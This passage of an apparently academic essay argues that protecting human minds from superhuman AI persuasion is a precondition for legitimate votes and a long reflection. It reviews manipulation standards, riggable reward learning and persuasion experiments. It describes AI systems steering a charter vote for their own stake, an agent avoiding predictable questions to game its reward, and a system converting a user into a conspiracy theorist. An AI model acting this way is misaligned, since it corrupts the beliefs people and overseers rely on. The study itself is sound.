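# Uncorrupted Belief Formation as a Precondition for a Long Reflection and Legitimate Consent

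## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Moral and political philosophy offers several procedures for deciding what to value or which institutions to accept, and they all give weight to what people believe, want or agree to. A person may test moral principles against firm convictions, and a population may vote on a constitution. Some philosophers want humanity as a whole to reflect for centuries before it does anything irreversible. These procedures become harder to carry out if AI systems acquire superhuman persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or want more reliably than any human could. The convictions and votes that go into them might then come more from the AI systems than from the people themselves. One response holds that protecting human minds is the first guarantee a world with superhuman AI needs, because every other guarantee depends on it.

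### A vote of 80 to 20

Suppose a country votes on a permanent charter that settles who holds power and how the country divides its wealth. For a year before the vote, almost every adult talks daily with an AI system about work, family trouble, the news and the charter. The systems stand to gain, because the charter gives them a share in public decisions that no later government may withdraw. Nobody stuffs a ballot box or threatens a voter, and the result is 80 to 20 in favour.

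If voters had spent the year reading newspapers and arguing with neighbours, most people would take an 80 per cent majority as a sign that the charter is decent and as permission to put it into force. A year of conversations with the systems makes both conclusions doubtful. The systems may have explained the charter well enough for people to see its merits, or they could have won the same majority for almost any charter. Asking the voters would not help much, since in both cases they would sincerely report that they had made up their own minds.

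The case is invented, though parts of it are close to what some people already expect. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill pictures AI systems as people's closest confidants and their advisers on whom to vote for. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, he adds that people already ask these systems for political information and advice on how to act, and that a handful of companies currently decide how the systems behave.

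### Four procedures

Reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and the political philosopher John Rawls gave it its best-known form. It starts from considered judgments, the moral judgments a person makes in conditions where distortion is unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls held that the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit and explain the judgments. Somebody who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that one should lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, has to give up one of these beliefs, and the method does not specify which. The person reaches equilibrium when judgments and principles fit together. In the wide version, which Rawls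 endorsed, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from outside ethics.

The long reflection is a proposed secure period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible decisions, such as whether to settle other stars. The philosopher Toby Ord makes it the middle phase of a three-part plan, quoted in *What is existential security*, in which humanity first lowers the risk of extinction and comparable catastrophes and keeps it low, then reflects, then acts on its conclusions. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this would take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. In passages that MichaelA (2020) gathers in *Quotes about the long reflection*, Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough about the broad shape of its aims before each irreversible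 step, not that it end with a finished moral theory. In the same collection, MacAskill envisions AI systems supplying arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong or hand it over only gradually.

Idealized consent is what people would agree to if they were better informed, more rational or free of distortion, whether or not they actually agree. The most famous example is Rawls's original position, in which he asks what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it alongside the older social contracts of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, and the "ideal observer" of Hume and Adam Smith, an imagined judge whose reactions serve as the moral standard.

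Democratic ratification is the approval of a lasting arrangement by a vote or another collective procedure open to the people it binds. The agreement must actually take place. Constitution-makers often require more than a bare majority, and Ord mentions large supermajorities as one way to guard against making an irreversible choice by accident. The arrangement may fix only a process, or it may fix outcomes too. MacAskill, in Wiblin's summary, takes the United States Constitutional Convention as a model because it fixed a process of deliberation and left the outcomes open. The charter in the example also fixes outcomes.

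### Lock-in and floor commitments

Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later people cannot realistically change them. History has few clear cases, if any, because rulers die, successors have their own ideas, and later readers find new meanings in old texts. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would remove much of this difficulty. People could preserve a detailed statement of values far into the future without losing any of it. With enough investment, they could also build institutions that pursued those values faithfully until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. Voters can ordinarily correct a mistake at the next election, but they might never get the chance to correct a mistaken vote for the charter.

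A floor commitment is a proposed minimal guarantee that would bind everyone after superhuman AI arrives, whatever else people leave open. Ord recognizes the tension in using such a commitment to limit lock-in, since it is itself a small form of lock-in. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, he concludes that humanity may best limit lock-in overall by locking in a few constraints. He also suggests a softer commitment, which later people could overturn only with great difficulty, as with most constitutions.

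The following list of candidates is provisional and unofficial. Adding or removing an item would not change the form of the argument below.

- Survival: nobody may expose humanity to a serious risk of extinction.
- No seizure of total power: no person, group or AI system may take control of everything.
- Subsistence: everyone has enough to live on.
- Reversibility: later people can undo major decisions.
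- Freedom to leave or dissent: people may criticise an arrangement, refuse to take part in it, or go elsewhere.
- Protection of minds: no system may shape human beliefs and values by superhuman manipulation.

Published proposals support the items unevenly. Survival and reversibility have the strongest support, since Ord's plan begins with safety from catastrophe and he offers "minimising lock-in" as a guiding principle for the period that follows. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill's essay on what condition society should aim for, has provisional counterparts to both and adds material abundance. Abundance is not quite subsistence, because a rich society can still let some of its members starve. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill argues against total power because he thinks any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view and, without equals who push back, is also less likely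 to improve it. The right to leave has the least support in these writings.

The work most closely related to the protection of minds is *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano wants people to have the time, space and safety to change in ways they themselves choose, while AI systems compete for money and power on their behalf. Persuasion makes deliberation hard to separate from competition, because people need to talk to one another to deliberate, and the same talk lets them manipulate each other. Christiano considers agreements that would rule out some kinds of manipulation, but he doubts that the problem has a clean solution.

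### Acceptance as evidence and as permission

People's acceptance of something can serve two purposes, and how we view the vote on the charter depends on which purpose we have in mind.

People's acceptance of something can play two roles. In its evidential role, acceptance indicates that what people accept is right or good. If six friends taste a soup and all say it is too salty, their agreement is good evidence that it is, but does not make it so. In its authorizing role, acceptance makes an arrangement permissible or binding, whether or not it is the best one. If a neighbour asks to borrow your car and you say yes, your answer makes it permissible for her to take it, even if lending it is foolish. Experts could not say yes in your place, even if they were certain that the loan would benefit everybody.

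The evidential role weakens by degrees, and elementary probability theory describes how. For someone unsure whether the charter is good or bad:

odds after the vote = odds before the vote × P(80–20 result | good charter) / P(80–20 result | bad charter)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good charter would get this result with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.1. An observer who began at even odds should now think it six times as likely that the charter is good as that it is bad. But if the systems could deliver the result with probability 0.95 for either kind of charter, the fraction equals 1 and the observer has learned nothing. She has not learned that the charter is bad, either. It may be excellent, and she will have to find out some other way, perhaps by reading it, though she too has spent the year talking to the systems. (The calculation would come out differently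 if the systems only ever campaigned for good charters. The vote would then be informative again, but only to someone who already had reason to trust the systems.)

Consent can authorize an act without being evidence that the act is wise. If you lend your car to anyone who asks, your agreement is no evidence that lending it to your neighbour is wise, but she still has your permission. Conversely, if she lies about where she is taking the car, your agreement may not permit the trip, even though you would have lost nothing by it. So the fact that the vote carries no information is not enough to show that the charter isn't binding. One would have to show that the systems' influence was of a kind that cancels consent, as fraud does. The philosopher Bernard Williams's critical theory principle is one attempt to specify when this happens. It holds that acceptance of a justification does not count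 if the power it justifies produced that acceptance.

The four procedures rely on these roles to different degrees. The long reflection is mostly a search for what is of value, so the participants' conclusions matter mainly as evidence. A ratification vote mostly serves to authorize a decision. Philosophers have used idealized consent both as evidence and as authorization, and it can be unclear which one a given writer intends.

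### The argument in steps

The case for putting the protection of minds first runs as follows.

1. Each of the four procedures takes people's beliefs and values as inputs.
2. The authority of each procedure depends on how people came to have those beliefs and values.
3. Superhuman AI systems could form people's beliefs and values in a way that disqualifies them as inputs.
4. So each procedure needs protected minds.
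5. The other floor commitments get their authority from these procedures.
6. So the protection of minds is prior to all the other floor commitments.

Premise 1, about inputs, is hard to deny for a vote. It also holds for reflective equilibrium, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles and theories have influence only through the judgments of the person deliberating. The premise is doubtful for idealized consent, because the people whose agreement counts are imaginary. But real people still have to decide what the imaginary people are like, and the discussion of actual and idealized consent covers whether that is enough to make real people's beliefs an input.

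The second premise makes authority depend on how a belief was formed. Parents, schools and advertisers shaped everyone's values before any AI system did, so if every outside influence disqualified a belief, no vote would ever have carried authority. The premise therefore needs a standard for uncorrupted belief formation, meaning a way of forming beliefs and values that leaves them fit to serve as evidence or as authorization. The discussion of what counts as uncorrupted belief formation compares candidate standards.

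Premise 3 is partly a factual claim about what AI systems can do to people's beliefs and values. The discussion of how far AI systems can shape beliefs tests this claim against experiments. Wei Dai's two problems also belong in that discussion. Well-meaning systems might corrupt human values by accident, and others might do it on purpose.

Step 4 does not follow from the premises before it, which are only that the systems *could* disqualify the inputs. A football result stands if the referee could have taken a bribe but didn't. To conclude that the inputs *need* protection, one must also assume that the systems probably will use their ability, or that nobody could tell afterwards whether they had. The need for protection also depends on whether a procedure can repair bad inputs by itself. Reflective equilibrium should do this to some extent, since it allows people to revise the judgments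 they began with. The answer may differ between procedures, so each of the four has its own test: reflective equilibrium with steered judgments, the long reflection when its participants can be influenced, actual and idealized consent, and democratic ratification.

The last two steps depend on where the other guarantees get their authority. A ban on exterminating humanity may not have to wait for anyone's vote or reflection, and if it does not, premise 5 is false for at least one item on the list. In step 6, "prior" means that the authority of the other commitments presupposes protected minds. It does not mean that protecting minds is more urgent than keeping people alive, and a dead population has no beliefs to protect. It is also unclear where the protection of minds gets its own authority if every procedure that might supply it needs protected minds. The discussion of whether protecting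 minds comes before every other commitment covers all three difficulties.

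## What counts as uncorrupted belief formation

Premise 2, that a procedure's authority depends on how people came by their beliefs and values, cannot require beliefs free of outside influence, because no such beliefs exist. A child picks up a language, a religion or none, and a sense of what is disgusting long before she can judge any of it, and she later relies on these when she does judge. The arguments she hears are outside influences too. People also need outside influence to learn facts about the world, such as that a bridge has collapsed.

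Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how asking a question can change the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want already influences what they want, and they call preventing AI systems from influencing preferences "an implausible goal". Some influence is also welcome, as when schools deliberately teach tolerance or health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

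The argument has to separate corrupting influences from acceptable ones, because every vote in history came out of influenced minds and a critic could otherwise ask why influence from AI systems should matter. A jury's verdict stands even though lawyers influenced the jurors, but not if one of the lawyers bribed them. The distinction can't be between human and artificial influence, because an AI system that corrects a false belief about a vaccine leaves a person better able to decide. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, has classification criteria that do not count it as a distortion when a chatbot helps users put into words what they already valued, or when users change a value because they got a fact wrong. Some ordinary influences may also be corrupting. The philosopher David Enoch has raised this possibility about consent shaped by injustice, which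 belongs to the discussion of actual and idealized consent.

### Four standards and a flood wall

Much of the philosophical work on manipulation is about what the manipulator does wrong. On the account that *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, manipulators try to trick people into violating what the manipulators themselves think are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Robert Noggle's version of this account as centred on the influencer. That focus makes sense for assigning blame, but a sincerely mistaken person can spread the same false belief as a liar, and an AI system may have no intentions at all. People also disagree about which ordinary tactics count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, sulking and playing on someone's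 fears as tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, but acknowledges that not everyone may agree.

The argument about protected minds requires only a standard for when a belief or value is fit to serve as evidence or as permission, so most of this can stay open. There are four candidate standards.

- Reasons: people hold the belief because of reasons they were able to weigh.
- Disclosure: people would keep the belief if they found out how someone had influenced them.
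- Sensitivity: the method that produced the belief would not have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion.
- Independence: the belief does not come from a party that gains by it.

Suppose a town votes on whether to build a flood wall that is worth its price. The town could be persuaded in several ways. In one case, a campaigner with nothing to gain has discovered that people who hear running water while they decide vote for flood walls, and that people who hear birdsong vote against them. She plays running water at every meeting, and the town reaches a true conclusion because of a trick. In a second case, an engineer makes an honest mistake in a long calculation and convinces the town that the wall would fail. In a third, an adviser who could talk the town into anything, and who wants only what is good for it, talks it into building the wall. In a fourth, a builder who hopes for the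 contract publishes a list of true facts that includes every flood since 1850 but omits the cost.

| Standard | Running water | Engineer's slip | Benevolent adviser | Builder's true facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | corrupt | sound | sound, if she argues | sound |
| Disclosure | depends on what voters do next | sound | unclear | corrupt, if voters would then change their minds |
| Sensitivity | corrupt | sound, if such slips are rare | corrupt, unless she counts as part of the method | corrupt |
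| Independence | sound | sound | sound | corrupt |

AI researchers mostly work with something like the reasons standard. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

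The engineer rightly passes this test. As El-Sayed and colleagues point out, rational persuasion can still end in harm when people lack a fact, for instance when someone persuades a parent to serve a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to it. A town can make an honest mistake without anyone having corrupted its thinking. The builder, however, is a problem for the reasons standard. Every item on his list is true and relevant and would survive any scrutiny, yet a different list of true facts could have turned the town against the wall. A system with superhuman persuasion that knows thousands of true facts and knows its listener might never need to lie to persuade them.

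The reasons standard is also hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) analysed about 3,000 discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge when somebody has changed it. In the model that predicted best, replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn this acknowledgement, while replies that used logic and evidence were slightly less likely to. A language model helped to label the replies, and the results are correlations, which could arise because stubborn posters attract more logical replies. Still, a standard that accepted only changes of mind produced by reasons alone would exclude a lot of good-faith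 debate. Disagreement isn't a useful warning sign of corruption either. Freeborn and colleagues describe models in which perfectly rational people see the same evidence and move further apart because they began with different background beliefs.

A disclosure standard handles the builder better, since voters can reconsider once they see what he left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion in a related way, as leaving people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes concealment central to manipulation, which it describes as covert optimization for an objective that users have not consented to and have no reason to suspect. But the standard depends on how much must be disclosed. If voters must also hear about every error in every argument, the engineer fails the standard too, because it now requires beliefs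 to be true.

A worse difficulty is that whoever shaped the belief may also have shaped the reaction to the disclosure. After a year of daily conversations, people might favour the charter and be delighted to learn how they came to favour it. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) relies on a hypothetical reaction instead. It defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Somebody then has to decide what those conditions are. The definition also wouldn't count the running water as manipulation if the townspeople would have chosen the wall anyway under those conditions.

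The running water and the builder's list both violate sensitivity, because birdsong or a different list could have produced the opposite vote. Sensitivity applies to a whole setting more than to a single speech. A good barrister can argue either side, so her success alone is weak evidence that her side is right, but when an equally good barrister argues against her, the outcome depends more on the facts. A town with several persuasive AI systems that disagree might therefore be better off than a town with one, unless the townspeople just follow whichever is most persuasive. The benevolent adviser is hard to classify because the townspeople would have believed her whatever she said, so their own judgment is not sensitive to whether the wall is any good. But she wouldn't have recommended a bad wall, so the adviser and the town together are sensitive to its quality.

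Independence is the standard closest to Williams's critical theory principle. Courts often use it when they look harder at a will that the main heir helped to write. As a general test, it is both too strict and too lax. It would rule out advice from doctors who earn money from treatments they rightly recommend, and persuasion by citizens who campaign for their own interests. Yet it would allow the influence of the campaigner with the running water, because he has no stake.

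### Evidence and permission need different standards

When acceptance is used as evidence, it must be sensitive, because sensitivity describes in words the ratio that determined how much evidence the vote on the charter could provide. Reasons, disclosure and independence still matter, but only because a vote that has them is more likely to be sensitive.

Permission does not have to be sensitive, as in the borrowed car example, but a lie about the destination can invalidate it. Such a lie is a failure of disclosure, because the owner would have refused if she had known, and of independence, because the person who kept her from knowing was the one who wanted the car. Both failures may be needed to invalidate consent, or one may be enough. Williams's principle gives one answer, and the discussion of actual and idealized consent compares others.

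Premise 2 therefore needs two standards, and the same vote can meet one and fail the other. If the benevolent adviser tells everybody what she is doing and has no stake in the result, the vote may well authorize the wall, but it does little to show that the townspeople saw the wall's merits for themselves.

### What steering does to a vote

The previous section used a single charter to show how a vote can lose its value as evidence. A long run of proposals makes it easier to see what partial steering does, and what happens if the persuader means well. Suppose half of the proposals that a government puts to its citizens are good. Left alone, people approve a good proposal with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The chance that an approved proposal is good is then:

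0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

Now suppose a persuader wants bad proposals to pass and can raise the probability that people approve a bad proposal to 0.9. If the persuader does this for half of the bad proposals, people approve bad proposals with an average probability of 0.55, and the chance that an approved proposal is good falls to 0.62.

| What the persuader does | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Chance that an approved proposal is good |
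|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Pushes half of the bad proposals | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pushes all of the bad proposals | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Decides every vote, backing only good proposals | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Decides every vote, but misjudges one proposal in five | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

In the second and third rows, the persuader does not influence decisions about good proposals. Good proposals pass as often as before, and for the same reasons, but a proposal's passing is now weaker evidence that it is good, because people have stopped rejecting the bad ones.

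The figure of 0.62 also applies to an observer of a single vote who thinks there is an even chance that a persuader would have pushed the proposal if it had been bad. Her doubt makes the vote weaker evidence even if no persuader was at work. This fills part of the gap in step 4 of the argument. If nobody can tell afterwards whether a system steered the vote, a serious chance that it would have done so weakens the vote as evidence. Permission is more robust, because a suspicion that the borrower might have lied does not cancel it if she told the truth.

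The last two rows describe a persuader whom people follow whether it backs or opposes a proposal. They approve what it backs with probability 0.9 and what it opposes with probability 0.2. If it backs only good proposals, approval is exactly as informative as it was with no persuader, but this now depends on the persuader's reliability instead of the citizens' own judgment. If the persuader misjudges one proposal in five, the probability that an approved proposal is good drops to 0.69, and if it guesses, to 0.50. In the one-in-five case, an observer would do better to ask the persuader than to rely on the vote, because a proposal it backs is good with probability 0.8 and the vote is only a noisy copy of its opinion. She would still need some other way to find out how often the persuader is right.

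### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Computer scientists have had the same difficulty designing agents that must learn what people want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The child would get a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker but only 1 for succeeding as a doctor, and so would rather hear "banker".

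The goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives each course of events a score. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h of what the agent did and observed. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle which reward function is right, whatever the agent does. Writing μ for a possible world:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds μ

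The agent can act to learn more about which world it is in, which affects the second factor, but it cannot affect the first, which links each world to a reward function.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition, which requires that the agent cannot shift its expected conclusion. At every point, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with must be the same whatever it plans to do. Otherwise, the process is *riggable*.

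If the child's parents always agree, it makes no difference which one he asks, and the process is uninfluenceable. If he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", he can choose his career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. In an intermediate case, each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer. The process is then unriggable, because his odds of each career are the same whichever parent he asks, but his choice of parent still determines his career whenever the two would disagree.

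In one simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" but never asked them. Until it heard the answer, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it valued collecting the banker's money at 4.9. Judged by the answer it was avoiding, its reward was −0.1. An AI system that depended on public approval might have a similar reason never to raise a question whose answer it could predict.

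Unriggability isn't enough to protect a vote, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and normally the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to make the other side's victory its goal instead. Either way, the probability that its goal is for white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. In the voting example, a persuader could similarly get people to approve good proposals with probability 0.2 and bad ones with probability 0.9. People would still approve 55 per cent of all proposals, so an auditor who checked only for a shift in average opinion would find nothing. But an approved proposal would be good with probability 0.18.

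Uninfluenceable learning comes much closer to the sensitivity standard, although it guarantees only that the agent tracks *some* fact it can't control. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual to achieve it. An agent told to pursue whatever goal people put in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal they would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the note. For the charter, a good equivalent question is how people would have voted without the year of conversations, but we can't learn that from the ballots.

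Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, so designers who want this protection have to settle a great deal in advance. That works better for a machine with a narrow task than for a long reflection, whose participants are supposed to revise their ideas about how to reflect as they go.

### Preferences that change along the way

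The child's goal is uncertain until he asks, but the question of whose judgment counts never comes up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. Standard models of an AI system's decisions contain states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change her cognitive state. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions she could come to have.

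Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now wants never to see them, but once converted, he would always want to. Suppose the system maximizes Bob's moment-to-moment satisfaction. The first conspiracy theory lowers the score by 100 points, but each later one raises it by 100, so over three steps or more the system's best policy is to convert him. If only his final opinion counts, converting him is the best policy even over a single step. If his initial opinion counts, the best policy is not to convert Bob, but if a person starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has reason to draw him back in whenever he recovers.

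Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind, and each either risks rewarding influence people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. One rule, which they propose themselves, permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to what would have happened without the system. In Bob's case, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

Their definition of influence is useful because it doesn't require anyone to start from nothing. A system influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing. That baseline includes the effects of parents and newspapers. A departure from the baseline need not be corruption, since good teachers also change how their students' preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right rule,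 because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. A boy who hates his piano lessons but is glad of them as a man could fit the same structure as Bob. This is a problem for the disclosure standard, which needs to specify *which* version of the person has to endorse the influence, because neither the earlier nor the later version is always the right judge.

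### People with no settled values

A voter who has never wondered whether later generations should be able to amend a permanent charter will say no if she thinks first of stability and yes if she thinks first of her grandchildren. An uninfluenceable process needs a fact that settles what she values, and here there may be none. In formal terms, Armstrong and colleagues can almost always supply one, because they prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected results, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. But when they construct the counterpart for the child whose parents answer independently, and both parents say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended. The envelope doesn't help the voter either, because what she would have written in it depends on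 what she happened to think about that morning.

The framework of Carroll and colleagues has a different gap. It gives the voter a definite reward function at every moment, so it always contains a starting point, but it offers no reason to treat that starting point as hers in any deeper sense if it came from the order in which she had her thoughts. Carroll and colleagues also admit that "the system does nothing" is hard to define in practice. It would be even harder to define after a year in which almost everyone talked to AI systems every day.

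Recent work suggests that such voters are common. Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences exist in several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that people partly construct them through interaction with tools, institutions and one another. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward personal focus, and notes that simply asking people about their values can change them. (How large and lasting such effects are is a matter for the experiments on AI persuasion.)

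*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human ratings that developers use to train language models, distinguishes genuine preferences from answers that reflect no preference. People often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant, and it can be genuine even if they would weigh those considerations differently tomorrow. At other times they have no preference and answer only because somebody asked, or their answer depends on the wording and order of the questions. A vote made up of answers that reflect no preference was poor evidence before any AI system influenced it, so steering it destroys less evidence. The *Who's in Charge?* criteria have a related problem, because they treat it as a healthy sign when users keep their original values, and some users have none on the question at hand.

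Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting how preferences may change rather than protecting a starting point. Among other limits, a system may not move preferences too far or too fast compared with a reference policy, may not increase factual error in the beliefs that feed into preferences, and may not leave people rejecting the outcome when they look back on it. The limit on factual error is the most useful for the undecided voter, because there are facts about what the charter would do even if she has no view about it yet. The test of looking back is weak on its own because it relies on the person's final preferences, so the converted Bob would pass it. The limit on the size and speed of change would therefore have to stop the system, but that limit depends on the reference policy, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. It might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

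Sensitivity can still be the standard for the undecided voter's beliefs about the charter's effects. It may not apply to how much she values permanence, because there may be no right answer for her to track. Suppose she forms her first opinion on this while talking to a system that gains from a permanent charter. She can still complain that the system had a stake in her answer and hid it from her, even though it overrode no earlier opinion of hers.

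## How far AI systems can shape beliefs

According to premise 3, superhuman AI systems could form people's beliefs and values in a way that disqualifies those beliefs and values as inputs. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gave early reasons to expect AI systems to be very persuasive. A system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it never tires of a conversation, and it has no reputation to lose. Large experiments have since supported part of the premise. AI systems can now change opinions on single political questions more than skilled people can, at least in text and for a while. Whether they could reshape a person's values is still mostly a matter of argument.

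### Contests with skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, four experiments in which persuaders tried to win over 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Half of the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

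Some of the human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers. Others had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 19 were professional canvassers, and 56 were competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

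| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems therefore moved opinions by about 13 points. In the main analysis, no individual crowd worker or debater had a larger estimated effect than the AI systems. Coaching didn't close the gap. Forty-three debaters returned to practise against the AI system that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. When each experiment was estimated separately, the AI systems' lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, and the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

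The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held the systems' replies to human length and speed. The systems normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The slower conversations had about as many turns as the fast ones, so tirelessness doesn't explain the lead. The advantage seems to come from how much the systems can write in a short time. It might be smaller in speech, which the researchers did not test.

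In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. The donations were real, but people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

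When the researchers asked about the policies again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Persuasion by facts, true and false

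The extra words were mostly information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found that information makes these systems persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

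Automated fact-checking rated only 81 per cent of claims across all the conversations as accurate, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used a different strategy. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive.

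Participants were bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were false and the participant's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

People in these studies changed their minds largely because they heard relevant information, much of it true, which is how people ought to change their minds. This suggests that a persuasive machine need not rely on trickery. But the researchers had assigned each system its position in advance. The systems are therefore closer to the builder with his selective list of floods than to the campaigner who plays running water, and the beliefs they produce are more at risk of failing the sensitivity standard than the reasons standard.

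In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that models supporting Donald Trump pushed Harris voters the other way, so the same method worked for opposite conclusions. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website.

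### Grounds for doubt

One plausible reason the shift was 3.9 points rather than 13 is that people have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies, though the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders in the 2026 experiments was also smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

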